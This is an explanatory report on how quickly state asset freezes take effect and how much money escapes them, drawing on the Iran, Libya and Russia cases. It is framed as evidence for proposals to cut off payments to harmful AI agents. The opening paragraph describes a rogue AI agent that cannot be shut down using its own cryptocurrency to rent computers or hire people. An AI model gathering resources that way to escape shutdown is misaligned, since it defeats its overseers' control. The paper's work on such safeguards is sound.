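# How quickly state asset freezes take effect and how much money escapes them

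## What an asset freeze is and how to measure its speed and leakage

An asset freeze, which US law calls blocking, is an order that forbids anyone holding a target's property to move it or let the target use it, though the target still owns it. States have frozen the money of hostile governments, banks, terrorists and drug traffickers for decades, and some writers on artificial intelligence now want to use the method against harmful AI agents that nobody can shut down. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that such an agent may have its own cryptocurrency wallet, and it could use the money to rent computers or hire people. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton (2025) suggested that withdrawing an agent's access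 to payment systems could serve as a "kill switch", with sanctions as the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists strict identity checks at online financial services among the ways to keep a rogue AI from gathering resources. Sanctions provide the most experience of cutting off someone's money quickly, so the speed and leakage of past freezes are direct evidence of whether the idea could work.

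Much of that experience is American, because banks worldwide settle dollar payments through accounts in the United States. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs the sanctions. Its predecessor dates from 1940, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). The predecessor's first purpose, after Germany invaded Norway, was to keep the Nazis from seizing the foreign exchange and securities of the countries they occupied. OFAC followed in December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. Britain's counterpart is the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI).

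### From the decision to the blocked account

A freeze begins with a political decision, which officials usually take in private and which seldom has a public date. The legal act follows. In the Libyan case, the President signed Executive Order 13566 on 25 February 2011, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Libyan Sanctions Case Study* (2015). The order covered the property of Muammar Qadhafi, his family and close associates, and the Libyan government, including its central bank. It rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Most freezes don't need a new order, because OFAC can name further people and companies under an existing one. This official naming is called a designation. Under a blocking programme, it puts the target on the SDN List, OFAC's public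 list of persons whose property US holders must block.

An order can take effect before it is published. The Federal Register, the US government's gazette, printed the Libyan order on 2 March, five days after it was signed, but the Treasury had announced on 28 February that banks had already blocked Libyan assets. For a designation, the relevant publication is the updated SDN List on OFAC's website. OFAC issues the list in several data formats, and anyone can sign up for an email when it changes.

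Private firms then carry out the freeze. The order binds all US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and US companies, including their foreign branches. A bank first has to load the new names into its screening software. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, calls for "timely" updates and for passing the changes on to offices abroad, but doesn't specify a number of hours.

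Next the bank looks for a match. It should check each funds transfer against the list before carrying it out, but it may check existing customers less often. FFIEC accepts that a bank with little sanctions risk might compare them with the list weekly, monthly or quarterly. An idle balance can therefore sit unblocked for weeks after its owner's designation, but no money escapes from it if the check on transfers works. Screening software misses some names and flags many innocent ones, so a person often has to decide whether the customer is the one on the list. OFAC accepts that this takes time, as long as the bank does not complete the transaction meanwhile. No rule obliges a bank to use software, or to scan at all. But the bank must block a target's property and not deal with the target, and OFAC can fine it for a violation it knew nothing about.

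Once the match is certain, the bank blocks the funds. OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002) explains that the bank moves them into a segregated, interest-bearing account on its own books, from which it may make only the debits that OFAC authorises. OFAC says the property is frozen, not seized, and the target keeps title to it. In the Libyan programme, as in most others, OFAC never took possession of the assets. The banks held them and were responsible for returning them once OFAC allowed it.

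The last step is the report to OFAC, which the holder must file within 10 business days of blocking the assets. By 30 September each year, the holder must also list all the blocked assets it held on 30 June. A government may therefore wait two weeks to learn what it has frozen, unless the banks report sooner. In the Libyan case the Treasury had a first figure in three days, so some banks evidently reported early.

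### Blocking, rejection, correspondent accounts and SWIFT

News reports often use "freeze" for several measures that affect money in different ways. An ordinary dollar payment between two foreign banks shows the differences. Suppose a trading firm in Istanbul owes a supplier in Hanoi $1 million. The firm's Turkish bank and the supplier's Vietnamese bank each have a correspondent account (an account one bank holds at another to make payments in a foreign currency) at the same New York bank. The Turkish bank sends the New York bank an instruction through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks but holds no money. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the Turkish bank's account and adds it to the Vietnamese bank's account. The Vietnamese bank then credits the supplier. Neither firm is American, but US law applies to the payment because it passes through a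 US bank.

If the supplier is on the SDN List, the New York bank must block the payment and cannot send the money back. FFIEC tells banks to execute the payment order and put the funds into a blocked account. Once the US bank has received the order, the sender cannot cancel or amend it unless OFAC agrees. The Istanbul firm no longer has the $1 million, the supplier cannot spend it, and it may stay in New York for years.

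A bank rejects a payment when it is unlawful but no blocked person has an interest in it, for example if it pays for a forbidden trade with a sanctioned country. In that case, the New York bank refuses to process the transfer and reports the refusal to OFAC, again within 10 business days. The Istanbul firm still has its $1 million and can try again in euros or through a bank with no American connection.

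The United States can also order its banks to close the Turkish bank's correspondent account. All of that bank's customers, including those who have done nothing wrong, then lose this route for dollar payments, but the measure by itself doesn't freeze anyone's money. It can also come with notice, as when OFAC issued such a ban against Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 24 February 2022 and set it to take effect thirty days later, on 26 March. Also in February, OFAC put another large Russian bank, VTB, under full blocking, which required US holders of VTB's assets to freeze them.

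Removal from SWIFT cuts a bank off from the messaging network but does not freeze its accounts. Econofact's *SWIFT Sanction on Russia* (2022) describes it as freezing a bank's ability to transact with the rest of the world, at least temporarily. That may be close to true for a bank with thousands of payments a day, since the alternatives are telex and error-prone email. But if the Turkish bank lost only its SWIFT connection, it could still use its dollars in New York, and the New York bank could lawfully act on an instruction that arrived some other way. Of the four measures, only blocking stops the target from moving assets it already has. The other three make those assets harder to use.

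### The 50 percent rule

Rich targets rarely keep everything in their own names, and no list could include every company they own. OFAC therefore treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, whether or not the company is on the list. Since August 2014, OFAC has added the stakes of different blocked persons together, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25 percent each.

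OFAC's *Entities Owned by Blocked Persons (50% Rule)* shows how the rule applies to two layers of ownership. In one example, a blocked person owns 50 percent of company A and 50 percent of company B, and A and B each own 25 percent of company C. A and B both meet the 50 percent threshold, so both count as blocked. Their stakes in C add up to 50 percent, so C counts as blocked too. In another example, the person owns 25 percent of A and 25 percent of B, and A and B each own 50 percent of C. Neither A nor B meets the threshold, so under the rule the person has no indirect ownership of C, and C is not blocked.

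Anyone who multiplies the percentages through will find that the person's economic share of C is the same in both structures:

0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.25

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.25

If blocked persons hold at least half of any company along the chain, that company's whole stake in the next one counts as theirs; otherwise, none of it does.

This affects how much a freeze catches. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule, although OFAC can designate a controlled company separately. A bank needs to know who owns its customers, and it cannot find this out from the SDN List. A US bank that only passes on a wire transfer between parties with whom it has no direct relationship usually has no way of knowing who owns them. OFAC still considers the transfer blocked property if the rule covers one of the parties. But it does not expect the bank to research unlisted parties in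 such cases, and would not take action against it for letting the money through if it had no reason to know the transfer was blocked. So some money that the law freezes still escapes, even though no bank has done anything OFAC would punish.

The threshold also gives a target who expects to be designated a reason to cut a 50 percent stake to 49. Even after designation, a genuine sale made wholly outside US jurisdiction can free the company's later dealings, but it does not release property that a US holder has already blocked. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) treats the target's interest as continuing when a transfer merely conceals it, but someone has to notice the concealment before the freeze can be enforced. The guidance lists a transfer shortly before or after designation among the warning signs.

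### Wind-down licences

OFAC can issue licences for transactions that a freeze would otherwise prohibit. A specific licence goes to a named applicant, while a general licence is public and covers anyone who meets its conditions. Many general licences are wind-down licences, which let people keep dealing with a sanctioned party for a fixed time so that they can finish or unwind their business with it. OFAC has used them for targets as different as Rosneft Trading, an arm of the Russian state oil company, and the Nicaraguan National Police.

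Wind-down licences help firms that have a cargo at sea or an unpaid invoice on the day their counterparty is listed. An instant cutoff would punish these firms for contracts that were lawful when they signed them. But the licences also mean that money can keep moving after the date on the order, and how much leaves depends on their terms. The Rosneft Trading licence covered only activities necessary for the wind-down, which is narrower than ordinary business, though a bank reading an invoice may struggle to tell the two apart.

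### Warning time, latency, reach and leakage

Four quantities describe how well a freeze worked. Warning time is the time between when the target could first expect a freeze and when it became law. Latency is the time between the freeze becoming law and the institutions holding the money blocking it. Reach is the share of the target's wealth held by institutions that will obey the order. Leakage is the value that leaves the target's reachable holdings before, during or after the freeze.

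These measures are less precise than they sound. The start of warning time is a matter of judgement, since it might be a public threat, a build-up of troops, or the day when sanctions hit somebody in a similar position. Latency differs between holders, so no single figure describes a case where the largest bank blocked assets within the hour and a small broker took three months. A wind-down period counts towards latency only for the dealings that the licence covers. Reach depends more on obedience than on geography, since a foreign bank that no US order binds may comply anyway to keep its correspondent account in New York.

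Leakage has different causes at different times. Before the freeze, the target moves deposits to a friendlier country or signs shares over to relatives. After the freeze becomes law but before it takes full effect, payments clear at banks that have not loaded the sanctions list, or go out under a wind-down licence. Afterwards, money escapes through unlisted companies, sham sales and banks that break the rules. In an invented example, a target has $10 billion, of which $6 billion is with institutions that will obey the freeze.

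| Period | Value that leaks | Left within reach at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | none | $6.0 billion |
| Warning time | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Latency | $0.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| After blocking | $0.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

The state freezes 40 percent of the target's wealth and misses the other $6 billion. Of that, $2 billion leaked, and $4 billion was never in reach because it was held in forms such as gold in the target's own vault or deposits in a country that ignores the order. The distinction matters because acting faster or with less notice would have saved some of the $2 billion, but freezing any of the $4 billion would have required more institutions willing to obey.

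Measured reach and leakage also depend on when counting starts, and a late start can make a freeze seem to leak very little. In this example, counting from when the target first had cause to worry gives a reach of 60 percent and leakage of a third of the reachable money. Counting from the day of the order gives a reach of 45 percent and leakage of only about a ninth, because the $1.5 billion that left during the warning time is treated as if it had never been in reach.

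### What official figures leave out

The cases below, from Iran in 1979 to cryptocurrency, can be compared only on these four quantities, and official figures seldom give any of them directly. Governments count the assets that holders report as blocked, so their totals miss money withdrawn before designation and money in banks outside the state's jurisdiction. Estimates of leakage and reach therefore have to come from other sources, such as central bank statistics, company registers and court files.

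Latency should be easier to measure, since every report should carry the date of the block. The Treasury's auditors examined 284 reports from the Libyan programme and found that OFAC had not recorded when any of them arrived. They could work out an arrival date for 109. Of these, 25 had arrived 16 days or more after the bank acted, including one that arrived 273 days after. OFAC reviewed the 25 and concluded that 13 were not late filings. For ten of those 13, the bank had used a wrong email address, and OFAC had not received the reports until more than 250 days after the block. That left 12 late reports, or 11 percent of the 109. This percentage can't be applied to filings in general, because the auditors had picked only reports that reached OFAC's database more than 30 days after the bank's action. A late report also doesn't show that the freeze was late, since the bank may have blocked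 the money on the first day and reported it late.

OFAC's totals are also unreliable. It calculates how much is frozen at a given moment by taking the banks' annual reports, adding later blockings and subtracting later releases. The auditors found that OFAC did not check that every bank had filed, and that its system did not record assets released under general licences. About a tenth of the sampled records also disagreed with the banks' own documents on an important point, such as the amount or the date of the block, which is needed to measure latency. OFAC agreed to start recording when reports come in.

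## Iran in 1979 and Libya in 2011: freezing a government's money in days

A government with savings in foreign banks can often see a freeze coming. Iran in 1979 and Libya in 2011 both had some warning, but each still lost access to billions of dollars within days of an American order. American officials had prepared for the freezes but had little idea how much money they would block.

### Iran

Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took Americans hostage. President Carter froze Iran's assets ten days later. In the meantime, according to Time's *Iran* (1979), he had asked the leading US banks to watch for movements in Iranian government accounts, and he had an order ready. At 5:45 a.m. on Wednesday 14 November, Treasury Secretary William Miller phoned to tell him that Iran was threatening to move billions of dollars out of US banks. Carter signed the order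 at 8 a.m. In the official announcement, *Blocking Iranian Government Property* (1979), the White House cited reports that Iran was about to withdraw its funds and acknowledged that it could not yet give a figure for them.

Abol-Hassan Bani-Sadr, an acting minister in Iran's new government, threatened to withdraw the country's money, but accounts differ on the date. Field and Adam, in *Why did Chase move so fast?*, an article in the magazine *Euromoney*, place his press conference on 14 November, when Tehran was eight and a half hours ahead of Washington. Carswell (1982), who was Deputy Treasury Secretary at the time of the threat, dates it to 13 November in *Economic Sanctions and the Iran Experience*. On either date, Iran had waited about ten days after the embassy seizure, and it announced the withdrawal before carrying it out.

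Carswell estimated that Iran had only $1 billion to $2 billion ready to move immediately. Perhaps another $6 billion could have followed over the next year, as Iran sold securities and its fixed-term deposits matured. The United States eventually blocked more than $12 billion, so an order issued a week later would probably have missed no more than about a sixth of that.

American banks applied the freeze quickly. On 5 November, Iran's central bank told Chase Manhattan to make a loan payment of just over $4 million on the 15th from the central bank's New York account. The freeze stopped the payment, and within days Chase and its American partners declared the whole $500 million loan in default. Field and Adam found bankers outside the United States who believed that at least one large American bank had frozen Iranian assets before Carter signed the order.

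Nearly half of the blocked money, $5.6 billion, was in foreign branches of ten US banks. The US government claimed authority over these deposits because the banks were American and because nearly all dollar payments cleared through New York. It had claimed the same authority in earlier freezes but had never used it to block a significant sum. By Carswell's account, using it against Iran raised the amount blocked from $6 billion to $12 billion.

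The Treasury did not use this power fully. When other governments objected, it released Iranian deposits in currencies other than the dollar, which allowed Amex Bank in London to repay £1 million to an Iranian state bank eight days after the freeze. It also left alone the dollar accounts that Iran held at foreign banks, and payments from them kept passing through New York throughout the crisis. Carswell thought that identifying the Iranian money in a foreign bank's New York account would have been difficult, perhaps impossible, without help from that bank's government.

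The Treasury took eight months to count the Iranian assets it had frozen. Its first estimate was a little over $8 billion, but the census found more than $11 billion, and interest later raised the total above $12 billion. When Iran released the hostages in January 1981, it got back a little less than $3 billion in cash. Most of the money in the foreign branches went to repay Iran's bank loans or into escrow as security for disputed loans.

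### Libya: 54 hours of preparation

*Sanctions in 72 hours* (O'Harrow, Grimaldi and Dennis, 2011), a *Washington Post* article, reconstructs the days before Executive Order 13566. Senior officials met at the White House at 8:30 a.m. on 23 February 2011, after the Libyan air force had bombed protesters and Qadhafi had promised on television to fight to the end. They ruled out military action for the moment because it might have provoked attacks on Americans still in Libya. Thomas Donilon, the national security adviser, instead asked the Treasury to prepare economic sanctions, a job that usually took weeks or months.

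The Treasury did not know where Libya kept its money, so its staff quietly asked contacts at US banks to look for assets controlled by the Libyan government, Qadhafi, his family and their associates. Some of the staff had worked on sanctions against Libya nearly a decade before, and they went back to a list of more than 400 Libyan people and organisations from a programme that had ended in 2004. Bank officials suggested further targets. Adam Szubin, then OFAC's director, said some banks were already asking their compliance departments what Libyan business they had before the Treasury called.

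The team hoped to catch $100 million or more. At 2:22 p.m. on Friday 25 February, about 54 hours after the Situation Room meeting, a Treasury official reported by email that the banks had found over $29.7 billion. Most of it was at one bank, which the Treasury has declined to identify. The President signed the order later that day. On Monday the 28th, the Treasury announced that banks had blocked at least $30 billion.

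The banks had therefore located the money before they had to block it, which kept latency very short. Monday's total was about the same as Friday's, so no large part of the money in that email can have left over the weekend. By 25 November the total had reached about $38 billion, so banks had blocked roughly four-fifths of it in the first three days. Some of the other $8 billion may have been in accounts that banks were slow to find, and some may have come from later deposits, interest and rising prices.

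### Why so little left, and what was out of reach

David Cohen, the Treasury's acting undersecretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, told reporters on 28 February that there was no evidence that Qadhafi or his agents had tried to withdraw funds before the order, CBS News' *Feds* reported. Cohen was speaking only three days into the freeze and had an interest in its success, but the total held steady over the weekend, which is consistent with what he said.

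It probably helped most that one bank held most of the money, so the Treasury could secure that share by getting the bank's cooperation. If Libya had spread $30 billion over hundreds of small accounts, two days of calls would have found less of it, and many more people would have known that a freeze was coming. Several banks did know, but apparently none warned Libya. Libya's slowness to move its money is harder to explain. It had been under US sanctions until 2004, and its government was shooting at protesters in front of the world's press, so it had reason to think a freeze was possible.

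The American order still reached only a minority of Libya's wealth. O'Harrow and colleagues cite estimates of $40 billion for the sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority, and $110 billion for the central bank's reserves. By 23 March the United States had frozen $32 billion, about a fifth of the combined total. Britain had frozen more than $19 billion, bringing the frozen share to about a third. Qadhafi also had cash at home and, according to Cohen, was still paying his troops and mercenaries.

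OFAC narrowed the freeze further on the day it began. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General, OFAC's first general licence under the order allowed dealings with banks owned by the Libyan government but incorporated in other countries. Blocking those banks would have hurt their other customers, but exempting them left Libya with banks it owned that could still do business in dollars.

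The United Nations imposed sanctions on Qadhafi and his inner circle on 26 February, but these did not yet cover Libya's state institutions. The European Union acted more slowly than the United States, adding the central bank, the wealth fund and three other institutions to its sanctions list about two weeks after the American order. The US freeze had warned these institutions, and during those two weeks no EU-wide order stopped them from emptying their European accounts. Cohen's assurance about withdrawals concerned the period before the US order, so it does not show how much they moved afterward. Western governments left a much smaller gap when they froze Russia's central bank reserves in February 2022.

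### The audit of OFAC's records

The Inspector General's auditors agreed with OFAC that the Libyan programme was an extraordinary success, but they found fault with its paperwork, including the missing arrival dates described earlier. The 25 reports that at first looked late came from nine submissions, because a bank can report many transactions at once. The late-filing rate therefore depends on the filing habits of a few institutions.

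OFAC was slow to enter reports of frozen Libyan assets in its own database. At least about a quarter of the 1,160 reports took more than 30 days to be entered, including all 284 in the auditors' sample. Banks sent many of the reports by fax, letter or email, and OFAC staff typed in the details by hand. Staff sometimes entered the same report twice, and the auditors found 27 duplicates, seven of which OFAC had not noticed.

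These delays let no money escape, because the banks had already blocked it. But the delays show that the Treasury relied little on the formal reporting system for its $30 billion figure. It got the figure by asking a small number of well-placed bankers, and it knew whom to ask because some of its staff remembered the last Libyan programme.

The auditors worried about this reliance on memory and recommended that OFAC record what had worked in each programme to help with the next. OFAC replied that it had better uses for its limited resources, and its officials argued that the programmes differed too widely for such reviews to be worth much.

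### Interest, fees and lawsuits

The United States lifted most of its freeze in less than ten months. It recognised the rebels' Transitional National Council as Libya's government in July 2011, and by December OFAC had released more than $30 billion. About $3 billion, mainly the Libyan Investment Authority's, was still blocked three years later. The UN Security Council also kept its freeze on the Authority and on a second state fund, the Libyan Africa Investment Portfolio. The stated purpose was now to preserve the money for the Libyan people, so leakage after 2011 meant anything that reduced the funds, including bank charges and their own managers' decisions.

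The largest sum in dispute is investment income. A frozen bond keeps paying interest, which may or may not be frozen too. Under OFAC's rules, the interest stays in the blocked account. The UN rules allowed states to let banks add interest to frozen accounts but did not plainly require it. In September 2011 the Security Council also narrowed the freeze on the Libyan funds to their existing foreign assets, leaving out new business. It was then open to dispute whether interest paid in 2013 on a bond frozen in 2011 counted as an existing asset.

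Much of the argument has centred on Euroclear Bank, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions and collects the income on them. The UN Libya panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024) reports that €2.837 billion in interest, dividends and coupons passed from frozen assets to Bank ABC in Bahrain before 23 October 2017. On that date, Belgian judicial authorities attached the Libyan assets at Euroclear, placing their own hold on them. A Belgian court lifted the attachment in January 2024, but made an exception for the €2.837 billion because other proceedings were still under way.

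The Panel, the experts who monitor the sanctions for the Security Council, called the attachment a violation by Belgium because the authorities had not followed the UN's exemption procedure. Its table of breaches does not include the transfer of income to Bank ABC, but the Panel recommended that states advise banks to credit income to the frozen funds, which would prevent more such transfers.

The Libyan Investment Authority complained that the freeze itself was eroding its assets, because Euroclear charged negative interest on some of its cash. It wanted to move the cash to Bank ABC. The Panel agreed that Euroclear had broken the rules by charging negative interest from 2017 without notifying the UN's sanctions committee. But it did not accept the charges as a reason to move the cash, because Euroclear had never applied negative rates to dollars or pounds, and those on euros and Norwegian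 kroner had since ended.

The Panel also calculated that the Authority's frozen assets had grown by 11.93 percent since 2011, which refutes the claim that the balance had shrunk. But the growth averaged less than 1 percent a year, well below inflation. The Authority had some reason to complain, because the money would buy less than it did when the freeze began.

The Authority's own record weakens its case, though. The Panel found that one portfolio the Authority had chosen and managed itself fell by 45 percent, from $3.180 billion to $1.747 billion. The Authority could not produce accurate consolidated accounts for any year from 2020 onwards. Its investment plan listed $9.757 billion in cash reserves, but the Panel reduced that figure to $5.979 billion after removing double counting and money the Authority had not yet received.

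FM Capital Partners, a London firm, managed the Libyan Africa Investment Portfolio's frozen investments from 2011 to 2023. The investments gained about $3.3 million in that time, while the firm received $178.9 million in fees. Britain had licensed the arrangement and notified the UN committee, which did not object. The Panel still counted the arrangement as a breach, because it went beyond routine upkeep of frozen funds and used up money that the freeze was supposed to preserve.

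Creditors and courts also sought the assets. The Global Sustainable Development Trust, which had a claim for damages against the Libyan state, tried to collect from the Authority's frozen holdings in Belgium. The UN committee refused to allow this in 2021 because the Authority was not a party to the dispute. In 2022 a Belgian investigative judge had €2.977 million of the Authority's money moved to the state office that handles confiscated property. A court later lifted this attachment, but the office still had the money in October 2024.

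In all, the Panel found that ten states and 16 financial institutions had repeatedly failed to comply. Most of the breaches were unauthorised fees or attempts to earn a return on idle cash, so they do not show that the freeze had collapsed. Banks in Britain, France, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Tunisia, as well as Libya's own central bank, had put frozen money into time deposits, which the rules did not allow. The Security Council changed the rule soon afterwards. Libya Herald's *UN Security Council Resolution 2769 updates Libya sanctions regime* (2025) reported that the Authority could now invest its frozen cash in low-risk time deposits, subject to conditions.

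### The search for a full inventory

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2819* (2026), adopted that April, calls on states to protect the frozen assets, for instance by ensuring that banks add interest and other earnings to the frozen accounts. This applies only where a state has permitted it, so the resolution narrows the old gap but does not close it. The resolution also lets the Libyan Investment Authority move its frozen holdings to a new custodian bank in the same country if the UN committee agrees that the move is unavoidable. O'Kane's *UN updates Libya sanctions guidance on frozen assets* (2026) reports that the Council updated its guidance on interest in May. The Authority's *LIA statement about UNSC Resolution 2819 (2026)* (2026) welcomed the resolution as an endorsement of its efforts to protect its assets.

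The same resolution asks states to support an audit by the Authority to establish the "aggregate amount, location and jurisdiction" of all its frozen assets. In June, Africa Intelligence's *UN appoints audit firm to review frozen Libyan funds* (2026) reported that the Security Council itself would soon appoint the auditors, who would examine every bank that holds the frozen funds. The Treasury took 54 hours to find nearly $30 billion of Libya's money in 2011, but 15 years later the Authority, which owns much of what is still frozen, has no verified list of where its frozen assets are.

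## Russia's central bank reserves in February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later, the United States and its allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves, which stood at about $640 billion. The ban was law in the EU and the United States by 28 February. It froze about $300 billion, ten times what American banks had blocked in the first three days of the Libyan freeze. But the allies had announced the ban before writing it, and Russia had spent eight years rearranging its reserves because it feared such a ban.

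### From planning to law

Planning began in November 2021, after Western intelligence detected Russian forces massing near the Ukrainian border. President Biden asked his Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, what the United States could do in response to an invasion. According to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022), senior American officials then spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states.

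The newspaper found that these planners had concentrated on which Russian banks to remove from SWIFT, and that the central bank had not been a priority. But on the Monday, a US official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022) that the allies had spent months discussing a freeze on the reserves and how to carry it out. Both accounts may be true, but the last three days look improvised. A few hours after the invasion, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington a written plan for punishing the central bank. Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister, pressed the idea on other EU leaders that night. Even on Saturday, when reporters asked whether the central bank was going on the SDN List, the official on the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2022)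 said the government was still deciding on the method.

Yellen was the last to agree. While she went through the details on Saturday, the Europeans worried that Moscow would hear of the plan, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked Draghi to settle it directly with Yellen. They had a deal by the evening, and the allies announced it that night, together with the removal of some Russian banks from SWIFT.

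The EU's ban, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022), is dated Monday 28 February and took effect on publication that day. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022), issued the same day, dates the EU's action to "last night", so the ban was probably in force before European markets opened. OFAC issued Directive 4 that Monday morning, with immediate effect. It forbade Americans to take part in any transaction involving the central bank, Russia's National Wealth Fund or its Ministry of Finance. OFAC had allowed more time for its other directives that week. The one on Russian government debt came with seven days' notice, and those on correspondent accounts and on new debt and equity came with thirty (Federal Register, 2022).

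### What could move over the weekend

For about a day and a half, Russia knew a freeze was coming, but no American or EU law yet stopped its central bank from moving money. Closed markets did the most to keep the reserves in place during that time. The eurozone's main system for large payments shuts at weekends, so an order sent on Saturday night to transfer a billion euros had to wait until Monday. Russia had a small opening to move dollars, because Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, starts Monday's business at 9 p.m. on Sunday, some ten hours before Directive 4. A bank that received a large Russian order then would have known from the news that a freeze was coming, but it had no legal duty to refuse.

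US and EU officials said Russia tried to move its reserves before the ban took effect. In a briefing that started at 7:04 a.m. in Washington on Monday, a US official said the central bank had been trying since Saturday's announcement to bring assets home or move them to safe havens. The allies had warned the Americans to expect heavy outflows on Monday morning, so Washington acted before its own markets opened. An EU official told the Financial Times of reports that Moscow had begun placing orders, which banks would have carried out on Monday if the ban had not been ready. Neither official said how much Russia had tried to move or whether any of it got out. Both were defending their own governments' policy, but their accounts agree.

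Not every ally was ready in time. British Treasury officials worked through the weekend to finish the details before London's markets opened at 7 a.m. on Monday. The briefing *Sanctions against Russia* quotes Britain's promise to bring in a ban "immediately". The government did so by amending its Russia regulations. On Monday morning in Washington, when the working day in Tokyo was already over, a US official still expected some of the G7 to follow.

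The central bank had already sold some reserves earlier that week to support the rouble, in its first intervention in the currency market since 2014.

### How a central bank holds its reserves

Foreign reserves are mostly entries in other institutions' records: deposits at foreign central banks and commercial banks, and bonds at securities depositories. If the Bank of Russia owned €100 million of German government bonds through Euroclear, a Belgian depository, then to get the money out it would have to tell Euroclear to deliver the bonds to a buyer, collect the payment in an account at a European bank, and exchange the euros for something else. A European institution could stop it at any of these steps. Sending the euros to a bank in Dubai would help little, since that bank probably keeps its own euros in an account in the eurozone.

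Russia therefore needed to swap its euros, dollars, pounds and yen for assets that no sanctioning country controlled, and few of those were available in such quantities. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, told the Financial Times that the Americans knew Russia could not find another convertible currency. Russia's safest asset was gold, which it kept in its own vaults. It also had yuan, which only China could have frozen.

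The Bank of Russia's figures for 1 January 2022 divide its foreign currency and gold as follows.

| Asset | Share | Position after 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 33.9% | issuer joined the ban |
| Gold | 21.5% | in Russia |
| Yuan | 17.1% | issuer did not join |
| US dollar | 10.9% | issuer joined |
| Pound | 6.2% | issuer joined |
| Yen | 5.9% | issuer joined |
| Canadian, Australian and Singapore dollars | 4.5% | issuers joined |

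### Why the ban caught about half

Gold and yuan made up nearly 39 percent of the total, so about 61 percent was in currencies whose issuers joined the ban. That share of $640 billion is roughly $390 billion. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said in March 2022 that the country had lost the use of about $300 billion. Some of the difference was probably dollars and euros held at banks in countries that had not joined. The $640 billion also included Russia's holdings at the International Monetary Fund, which the Bank's breakdown leaves out.

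Other estimates were higher. The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a research group on central banks, estimated that the allies had neutralised about two-thirds of the reserves, or some $430 billion. When a reporter asked on Saturday how much of the $630 billion was subject to the sanction, the White House official answered "all of it". The official reasoned that Russia needed Western banks to sell it roubles in exchange for its reserves, so even the reserves held outside the West had lost much of their use. This reasoning concerns how useful the reserves were rather than how much of them the allies could block. Russia could still spend its yuan in China and sell gold to any willing buyer.

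Russia had started to reduce its exposure after 2014, when the West imposed sanctions over its annexation of Crimea. At the start of that year, gold made up about 8 percent of its reserves, and it held almost no yuan. The same coalition could then have frozen around nine-tenths of the total. By 2022 Russia had moved about another 30 percent of its reserves out of reach, close to $200 billion of the $640 billion total, which is more than it could have saved by selling assets over a weekend.

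Much of Russia's other rearranging of its reserves did not protect them. In the second quarter of 2018 it cut the dollar's share from over 40 percent to about 22 percent and put a large part of the proceeds into euros and yen. It also moved many of its remaining dollars from the United States to other countries, as a US official noted in Monday's briefing. These steps would have worked against sanctions by the United States alone, but they failed because Europe and Japan joined in. Russia seems to have counted on them not to.

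### A ban on transactions

OFAC's Directive 4 prohibited "any transaction" involving Russia's central bank, including transfers of assets to it and currency trades on its behalf, but did not block its property in the US legal sense. The law firm White & Case's *US Expands Sanctions to Include Russia's Central Bank and Direct Investment Fund* explains that OFAC put the central bank on a separate list for targets that face restrictions short of full blocking. The same day, OFAC did block the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a much smaller state investor.

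A bank in New York that held Russian government dollars could not pay them out or exchange them. The Treasury said that Directive 4 "effectively immobilizes" the assets. Unlike the rules for blocked property, the directive did not at first require holders to report what they held. OFAC added a reporting requirement in 2023, with the first reports due by 18 June and annual reports after that. For almost 16 months, therefore, the US government had no formal count of the Russian state assets held by American institutions.

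US officials also overstated the ban's scope. One told reporters that nobody anywhere could now deal with the central bank in dollars, but the directive bound only Americans and affected foreign banks only when their dollar payments passed through New York. A foreign bank might not have needed to send a payment through New York if it moved dollars from the central bank's account to another customer's on its own books.

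OFAC's directive came with a general licence that allowed certain energy-related transactions with the central bank. The US government wanted Russian oil and gas to keep flowing, because a price spike would have hurt Western consumers and raised the Kremlin's income from the oil and gas it still sold. The EU's narrower exception let member states authorise transactions strictly necessary for financial stability. Neither exception gave Russia general access to its frozen reserves, but the energy trade brought it new foreign currency every day.

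### Whether export earnings made up the loss

Many people argued in 2022 that Russia had replaced the frozen money by selling oil and gas. The Bank of Russia's figures partly support this. The current-account surplus, roughly what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there, rose from about $120 billion in 2021 to about $230 billion in 2022. In the spring of 2022, economists at the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, had forecast a surplus of up to $240 billion. Robin Brooks, then the institute's chief economist, argued that the energy trade was undoing much of the effect of the freeze.

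A year's surplus equaled about three-quarters of the $300 billion frozen. But without the freeze, Russia would have had both the reserves and a surplus. If 2021 is taken as a normal year, the increase over 2021 was about $110 billion, a little over a third of the frozen amount. High prices account for only part of that increase, because Russia also imported less as a result of sanctions and the departure of Western firms.

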